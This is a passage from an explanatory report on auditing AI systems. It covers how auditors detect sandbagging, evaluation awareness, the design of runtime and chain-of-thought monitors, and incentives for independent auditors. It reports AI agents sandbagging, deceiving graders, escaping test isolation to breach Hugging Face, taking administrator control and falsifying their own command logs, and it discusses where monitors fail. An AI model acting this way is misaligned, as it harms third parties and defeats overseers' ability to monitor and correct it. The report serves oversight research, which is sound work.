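| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, a different one each time. It falsely accused all three harmless models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it even wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident anyone should deploy.

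Reading transcripts and varying prompts misled the team most, because the harmless models' habits looked like concealment. The probes would have done somewhat better. They correctly indicated deception by one sandbagger across many tests, but they also reacted to harmless habits, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The researchers tried further methods after learning the answers, including sparse autoencoders and adding noise to the activations. Some looked promising, but there was no strong evidence that any would have won the game.

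Training worked best, and a single correct answer from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. Training on answers from other tests didn't work, nor did training the model not to refuse. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises, where it would probably have caught Oak. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

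An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need that proof. If one demonstration raises a model's score on a biology test from 40% to 70%, the auditor can treat 70% as its ability, whatever the reason for the increase. Taylor and colleagues similarly advise developers to train possible sandbagging away for now. An unchanged score is less reassuring, because the red team trained the underperformance in directly, and a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals may be harder to correct. The experiment also had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

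### More realistic tests

Most tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify each as a test or a real conversation. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Much of what gave the tests away was their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

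Realistic scenarios can make a test harder to recognise. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. But OpenAI has found that stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool outputs, artificial data and suspiciously convenient obstacles, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A scenario that convinces one generation may not convince the next, so the auditor should recheck it on each new model before comparing scores. A drop in stated suspicion doesn't prove that a test has become more convincing, because the model may just have stopped mentioning its suspicions.

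### Replay of real usage

Replay avoids most artificial cues by having the new model write the next answer in a real conversation, much as Treutlein and colleagues did with their sabotaging models. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and found that replay produced about as much awareness as real use. These are their figures for GPT-5.2:

| Measure of awareness | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming |
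| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another copy of the model calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

Replay also lets an evaluator predict how often a model will misbehave and check the prediction after release. For kinds of misconduct that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its predictions of the rates themselves were weaker, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. Williams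 and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product.

Rare failures are harder to catch. Replaying a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old conversations also contain few of the opportunities that a more capable model will encounter.

Agents are harder to test this way because the new model may issue a command that the old one didn't, and connecting an untested model to live systems to get the response would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the response. When it had no extra information, a judge took the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. With the original transcript, the codebase, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.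 The model being tested may still notice signs of simulation that the judge misses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed tasks from Codex, the company's programming tool. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records.

An outside auditor without access to a developer's records can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, and the developer has no say in which conversations the auditor uses. But nobody has shown that this method works for agents.

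### Suppressing the representation of a test

An auditor with white-box access can suppress the activation pattern that marks a test. If the model then misbehaves more often, its awareness of being tested was probably holding it back. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios that offered it a temptation. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports modest increases in certain kinds of misconduct after the same intervention on that model.

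If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't change its behaviour, the awareness may have no effect, or the suppression may have missed the relevant pattern. To help tell which, an auditor could first confirm that the technique works on a model whose behaviour is known to depend on this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only when it identifies the situation as a test. Steering its activations towards ordinary use reduced this behaviour. Suppression can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so the auditor should check that removing a random pattern of similar strength doesn't increase misconduct just as much.

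### Comparing tests with records of use

After release, an auditor can compare test results with records of what the model did in similar real situations. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI did this for six models, using a test of whether an agent respects a warning that blocks its way. Infobae reports that all six did *worse* in the test than in matched Codex records, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models stated that they were in a test in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real cases.

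Evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model misjudges what is being tested, as these models often did. The success rate was 61.3% in runs where the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% in runs where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. This is presumably because a model that suspects a warning is a trick has a reason to ignore it.

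The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and a guess about the purpose may partly reflect how confusing the scenario was. A larger drawback is that records of real use exist only once people are using the model, so auditors can use this comparison to correct the next audit but not to decide whether the model was safe to release. The comparison also misses misconduct that left no trace in the records.

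### Harmless awareness or a worthless result

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much more stated awareness of being tested than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour so far. Earlier research also found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that only 5 of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% between their compliance in observed and unobserved conditions, and another that stated awareness has little effect on behaviour.

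The replayed Codex tasks support this view too. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model stated awareness of being tested, the figure was about 57%. If Astra had behaved well only in the tasks it called tests, its advantage should have shrunk. Unstated awareness could still explain some of the advantage, and Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did.

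Apollo Research was much more sceptical after testing Astra for three days. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, in 41.1% of runs at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, Astra stated that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo had already declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that it cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason.

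Stated awareness alone can't account for Astra's result. If Astra had recognised half of the runs and behaved well in those, its rate in the rest would be about 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%. To conceal a rate as high as Sol's, it would have had to recognise about 99.5% of the runs. Such a high share may be plausible, since GPT-5.2 identified nearly all standard tests when asked directly. Apollo's caution is therefore reasonable if most of Astra's awareness goes unstated and Astra acts on it, but neither figure shows whether this happens.

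Bad results are open to the same doubt. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the attacks are weak evidence of how it would act on real systems. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before overstepping their limits, so an auditor can't simply dismiss the attacks.

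Experiments that change the model's belief about whether it is being tested, while keeping the task the same, can separate the two views. One way is suppression. An easier way, which needs only chat access, is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and the line may have acted as a warning. The contrast still suggests that the effect of test awareness on results can go from nearly harmless to seriously misleading within one release, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a modest effect measured in the previous model.

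That makes cheema's criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card fair. The card reports how often the model is aware of being tested, but gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this makes it behave. Auditors should publish the failure rate with and without the change in belief, with a margin of error for the difference. If they can't run this experiment, they should describe a clean result as evidence of how the model behaves in tests.

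## Monitoring systems in use

A monitor checks what a model does in real use, so nobody has to assume that its behaviour in tests carries over. Monitoring is mainly meant to reveal what the model might hide, but alarms also leave a record of what the developer knew and how it responded, which an auditor can use to check the developer.

Designers of a monitoring system must decide what to record, how much of it to check, which monitor to use, when to raise an alarm, who reviews the alarms, and what happens after a confirmed case. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a very sensitive alarm is useless if nobody has time to read what it flags.

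### What to record

At minimum, a monitoring system records every command the model issues, every file it changes and every message it sends, along with the response and the exact time. The model's chain of thought can add the reason for an action. If a coding agent deletes a backup, the action record shows the deletion, and the chain of thought may show whether the agent mistook the backup for a temporary file or wanted to remove evidence of a failed test.

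Activations take up much more storage than text. Suppose a model has 80 layers, computes 8,000 numbers in each layer for every token, and stores each number in two bytes. A transcript of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes as text, but its activations take up 12.8 gigabytes. Running a probe while the model works and storing only the probe's score is more practical. The developer can also recompute the activations later by running the model on the saved text, as long as that exact version of the model has been kept.

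The monitored system must not be able to change these records. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

### What to check, and with which monitor

An automated monitor has to check every transcript to catch rare and serious faults. If ten of a million daily transcripts are bad, a random 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Sampling is good enough for common faults. If a model overstates its success in 2% of transcripts, the same sample contains about 200 cases, enough to track the rate. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all customer use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, much as it does internally, and this uses significant computing power.

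Human reviewers can concentrate on the tasks most likely to cause trouble. In ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face breach, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An agent that keeps trying an impossible task has few legitimate methods left, so such tasks deserve extra attention.

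The monitor also has to cover enough of a task at once. An agent might copy a password while debugging and use it an hour later to read somebody's messages. A monitor that checks one command at a time could miss the problem in either step. After OpenAI found new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, it added monitoring of the whole run before restoring limited access.

A small classifier can process everything with little compute but misses subtle cases. A large reasoning model can catch more of them but needs more compute. Most designs should use both because there is so much material to monitor.

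### Alarm thresholds and review budgets

Suppose a system produces a million transcripts a day, ten of them bad, and a monitor detects 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. It flags nine bad transcripts and about 1,000 good ones. If reviewers have time for 200 of these and choose them at random, they find about two bad ones. At five minutes per transcript, the review takes nearly 17 hours of work a day.

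If a more careful monitor screens the 1,009 flagged transcripts before the reviewers see them, and keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, the reviewers receive about 28 transcripts, eight of them real cases. Two people can read them all in a morning. Because the careful monitor screens so few transcripts, it can cost 100 times as much per transcript as the first monitor and add only 10% to the bill.

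The threshold is the score at which the cheap monitor flags a transcript. Lowering it catches more bad transcripts but raises more false alarms. The table includes a lower threshold with a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Its figures are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every real case they read.

| Set-up | Transcripts sent to reviewers | Real cases among them | Real cases found by reading up to 200 |
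| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap monitor only | 1,009 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Cheap monitor, then careful monitor | 28 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Cheap monitor only, lower threshold | 10,010 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Lower threshold, then careful monitor | 209 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

With only the cheap monitor, lowering the threshold makes things worse because the real cases get lost among the extra false alarms. With both monitors, lowering it helps a little but requires about seven times as much reading. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the harm. Most companies would accept it to catch sabotage of a safety system, but not to catch rude answers.

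The 2% figure is the least reliable one, because good transcripts that one monitor wrongly flags are likely to look suspicious to another. The designer therefore has to measure the careful monitor's false alarm rate on transcripts the cheap monitor has flagged. If the careful monitor keeps 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, reviewers receive about 208 transcripts a day. The careful monitor also can't catch a bad transcript that the cheap monitor never flagged.

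A team without a second monitor should at least read the highest-scoring transcripts instead of a random 200. It can also sort alarms by severity. OpenAI rates misconduct from 1 to 4, where 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and none at severity 4, while 13.62% of tasks received a flag at severity 1 or 2. At the same rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags and 136,000 minor ones. People could investigate each serious flag, but they would have to rely on counts and samples for the minor ones.

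Severity 4 means that the misconduct appears to be part of a broader plan. So far, only false positives and synthetic tests have triggered a severity 4 alarm. This is expected when the alarm is for something very rare, and is no reason to switch it off, but staff who have seen only false alarms may be slow to believe a real one.

### Who reviews an alarm, and what follows

The person using the model often understands the task best. IT Brief New Zealand reports that users of OpenAI's long-running model can inspect a session the monitor has paused and decide whether it should continue. That works for simple misunderstandings, such as when the monitor pauses an agent for deleting files the user wanted gone. But the user also wants the job finished, and may approve an action that harms somebody else. Serious alarms should therefore go to someone with no stake in the task.

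After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. At 28 alarms a day, 20 of them false, staff could pause a lot of harmless work, so it makes sense to reserve the rule for the most severe alerts.

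Once reviewers confirm a case, they should stop the run and copy the records before anyone cleans up. They should then search older records for the same behaviour, since the first case noticed is rarely the first that occurred. People outside the company may need a warning, and the law may require a report. An independent auditor should be able to see every serious alarm, the decision that followed, and who made it, so that the auditor can check whether the developer acts on alarms.

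### Why reading the chain of thought helps

A reasoning model works through a difficult task in writing, so its plans often appear in the text before it acts on them. When OpenAI searched stored reasoning after the breach, it found the models were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive an automated grader. Actions alone may not reveal a model's motive, for example when it does badly on a safety research task and may be sandbagging.

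OpenAI compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. In some tests, OpenAI adds a hint to a question and the monitor must judge whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model's work has a property that researchers can check separately, such as containing code that cheats. On average, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs, and longer reasoning generally helped.

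In separate sabotage tests, however, monitors that could see the actions did significantly better than those that saw only the reasoning. The results are compatible, because switching off a safety system leaves an obvious trace in the action record and a deliberately poor answer doesn't. A monitor should therefore see both the reasoning and the actions.

OpenAI's summary score is less useful for setting a threshold. It is, in effect, the detection rate multiplied by the share of good cases that the monitor does not flag. With a detection rate of 90%, raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers the score only from 0.899 to 0.891, but it adds 9,000 false alarms a day in a system with a million transcripts a day.

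### How training can make the reasoning uninformative

If developers use the monitor in training to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. Training rewards both equally, and when an honest solution is hard to find, no longer mentioning the cheating may be the easier change.

Suppose a model cheats on 20% of its tasks and its reasoning shows the cheating in 95% of those cases. A monitor that reads the reasoning then detects cheating in 19% of tasks. After training with the penalty, the model still cheats on 20% of tasks, but its reasoning shows the cheating in only 5% of those cases, so the monitor detects it in 1% of tasks. The developer sees detected cheating fall by about 95% and has lost its best way to discover that the actual rate hasn't changed.

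Developers can do this unintentionally, for example by rewarding reasoning for being polite or easy to read, or by training a new model on examples with the embarrassing parts removed. An auditor should therefore ask to see what the reward programs take as input, as well as what they reward. Since the breach, OpenAI has been extending its use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training, and the effect on monitoring will depend heavily on whether those models' input includes the reasoning.

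### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about its misconduct than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

Most of the decrease comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and more often nearly empty, so the monitor has less evidence. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in others. For example, when a patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. A monitor that reads everything also did worse on Astra than on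 Sol overall, although one that reads only actions did better.

Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, and has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI measured this control by giving models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. This control removes one reason to trust the written reasoning, though it doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage unnoticed, Astra sometimes avoided the alarm that pages the security team, but a more sensitive monitor with the full record caught nearly every attempt.

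OpenAI doesn't yet know the cause. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise the reasoning to any significant extent, and it has largely ruled out the model's architecture. The model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to work without reasoning. Indirect pressures could still be the cause, and they would be harder for an auditor to find than code that scores the reasoning.

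OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that monitoring is only an extra layer of protection and that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol. This is partly reasonable, since a well-behaved model may do less harm than a badly behaved one even if it is harder to monitor. But the evidence that Astra behaves well comes partly from reading its reasoning, so that evidence weakens as the reasoning reveals less.

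OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read activations. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do its present job. That forecast is based on one large drop between two models, which OpenAI may manage to reverse. Still, a developer that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring should already be testing alternatives.

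### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal research model. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

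| Date | What came to light | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
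| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown AI model | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began to investigate |
| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI found matched those taken from Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment |

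Forty-six days passed between the first sighting and the break-in, and for most of that time OpenAI had both records and alarms. The transcripts contained the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on staff use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. When people noticed something, they treated each event as a separate technical problem. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't understand what the message board meant, even after the outage.

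The alarm on 19 July was partly luck, because it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. If the agents had not made that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

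OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. METR's investigation didn't cover this claim. It may well be true, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI improved its detection of these behaviours after studying the incident, so catching this case is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. A page alone would not have been enough, since on 27 June staff investigated an alarm, identified the test responsible and let it run. The new rule on pausing might have changed that outcome if someone had rated the alarm as severe.

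### What investigators could reconstruct

Hugging Face had to begin its investigation without knowing whose model had attacked it. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face could learn from these logs what the model did on its systems, but the model's reasoning and original instructions were in OpenAI's records.

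OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days on site and received over 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning. To check how complete this record was, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

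OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily leave out agents that only planned or encouraged it. It later supplied 1,196, selected by whether the agent had used the board, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report. Auditors who receive transcripts should always ask how they were selected.

The records also had gaps that better logging would have prevented. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. Many transcripts were missing small parts. In about 7%, agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands, always on a small scale and in ways obvious to a reader. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with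 METR's finding unless the monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR received.

The message board was less reliable as evidence because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out. The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

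Reading the transcripts was the largest problem. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The copies produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One copy described an agent's conduct without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading.

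METR's main findings are probably sound, because the investigators read many of the key passages themselves. Its anecdotes and its impression of the agents' motives deserve more caution. A monitor can have the same weakness, which is another reason to use models from more than one developer.

### The privacy cost

An agent working for a customer may handle private emails, medical documents or a company's source code, and a monitor that covers every task reads all of it. Even automated reading creates a risk, because the developer has to keep or process material that it might otherwise discard, and the risk increases when a person opens the transcript.

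Much of the intrusion on privacy comes from false alarms. In the worked example, the cheap monitor alone flags about 1,000 innocent transcripts a day. If reviewers read 200 flagged transcripts a day, they open roughly 72,000 innocent ones a year. Adding the careful monitor cuts this to about 7,300 while finding more than four times as many real cases. The developer can reduce the intrusion further by masking names before review and logging who opens each transcript.

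How long to keep records is a harder choice. The first message on OpenAI's board dates from 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the records of how the incident began. Those records came from test and training runs, which were not serving customers. A developer can keep such records for a year or more with little effect on customers' privacy, and delete unflagged customer transcripts much sooner. Before July, OpenAI was monitoring its research runs less closely than its coding agents, although thorough monitoring probably intrudes least in research runs.

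### Testing a monitor with seeded cases

If a monitor raises no alarms, the model may be behaving well or the monitor may not be working. As with planted faults in a model, the auditor can test the monitor by adding transcripts with known misconduct to the ordinary stream and counting how many it flags.

If the monitor catches 90 of 100 seeded transcripts, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 82% to 95%. The auditor should report the result separately for each kind of misconduct, since a monitor that catches 90% overall could catch every file deletion and miss nearly all the deliberate mistakes. Reviewers estimate the false alarm rate by judging a sample of the flags raised on ordinary traffic.

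The seeds should also test the reviewers. If reviewers don't know which transcripts are seeds, the auditor can measure how many seeds they dismiss and how long they take to respond, including overnight and at weekends. On 27 June the alarm worked but the decision-making failed, a weakness that testing the software alone would not have revealed. Someone must know which cases are seeds so they can step in before staff respond to one by shutting down real work or warning a customer.

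Past incidents are a good source of seeds. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and that the new controls caught far more of the misconduct. But OpenAI built those controls with these failures in mind, so an auditor should also write some seeds that the developer has never seen, and use people who actively look for weaknesses. METR found new vulnerabilities this way in three weeks at Anthropic, and so did METR and Redwood Research in their summer pilot at OpenAI.

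Seeds also go out of date when the model changes. A monitor might catch 90% of seeds based on Sol's transcripts and far fewer based on Astra's, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. The auditor can make new seeds by instructing the new model to misbehave in a closed test environment, then removing that instruction from the transcript before the monitor reads it. The auditor needs to repeat the test with every major release, ideally before the developer relies on the monitor to justify that release.

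## Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor that tests a developer's monitors with every major release needs steady funding. The developer is the obvious source because it has the money and wants a report to show to customers and governments. But a developer that pays for the audits and has something to hide can choose a lenient auditor and keep renewing the contract.

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year, and a critical report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Criticism costs the auditor $400,000 on average. A lenient report costs the auditor money only if somebody later discovers the fault it left out. If that happens 5% of the time, and each discovery costs the auditor $5 million in other business, leniency costs $250,000 on average. The auditor earns more by being lenient if the chance of discovery is below 8%.

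Reputation can keep auditors honest, as they often argue, if faults come to light often enough. But hidden objectives in AI models may not come to light for years, and a later auditor may be unable to tell whether the original search was careless or unlucky. Auditors also have a reputation among the companies that hire them, and being known as lenient brings in work. Even an honest auditor may go easy on a client. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that people deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try.

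### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different rules help comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the state of Gujarat let researchers change how auditors got their work and their pay. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons and reported to the regulator.

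The system already had formal safeguards. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

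The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them carried on as before. The other 233, chosen at random, had a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
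3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

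Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took unannounced readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
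| Engineers' readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It didn't end them, because auditors still placed far more particle readings just below the limit than the engineers did. ("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a made-up figure attracts little attention.)

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The share of readings these firms reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system. Firms that were willing to falsify readings for a client mostly did not do so when the client no longer chose or paid them and somebody checked their work, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

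Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

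The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine. They also estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

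### Which part of the reform did the work

Nobody knows how much each of the first three parts contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and the sample was too small to test each separately. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations exactly when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately soon after engineers had rechecked one of their plants, presumably because they realised another recheck was possible.

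The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor that is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in work, and occasional checks may not outweigh that. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will skip them. An AI regulator that adopts only the cheapest part, such as a fixed fee, shouldn't expect an 80% drop in false reports.

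The experiment also lasted only two years. With more time, the plants or their auditors might have started bribing the engineers, as theories of collusion predict.

### A true reading to check against

Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer and paying auditors from a pool would work much the same way in AI as in Gujarat. The repeat checks are harder to copy. An engineer who returns to a chimney ten days later with the same equipment can measure its true level of emissions, but if two auditors agree that a model has no hidden objective, they may both have missed the same one.

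Some findings in AI audits can be checked against something close to a true value. A second auditor can rerun a test of dangerous abilities on a stored copy of the same model, or compare the number of serious alarms in the logs with the number the first auditor reported. It can also repeat an interview, although people's memories and willingness to talk change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise important alongside access.

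For hidden objectives, the nearest substitute is a test model with a planted fault, which the auditor receives without knowing it is a test. This resembles David Rahman's proposal to plant occasional violations. Duflo and colleagues point out that the engineers in Gujarat didn't need to plant anything, because pollution varies on its own and an auditor who hasn't measured it can't guess the figure. If hidden objectives are rare, an AI auditor can save effort by guessing "no hidden objective" and will usually be right. So a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor would mostly reward clean reports. It would also discourage unusual methods that might find something the second auditor can't confirm.

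As in the inspection game, weaker checks require larger penalties. An auditor might gain $400,000 from leniency and face a 20% chance of a second check. If that check always exposes a false report, the auditor must lose at least $2 million when caught to deter it. If the check exposes only 30% of omissions, the chance of exposure is 6%, and the loss must be nearly $7 million. Most AI evaluators are small nonprofits that would go bankrupt before losing that much.

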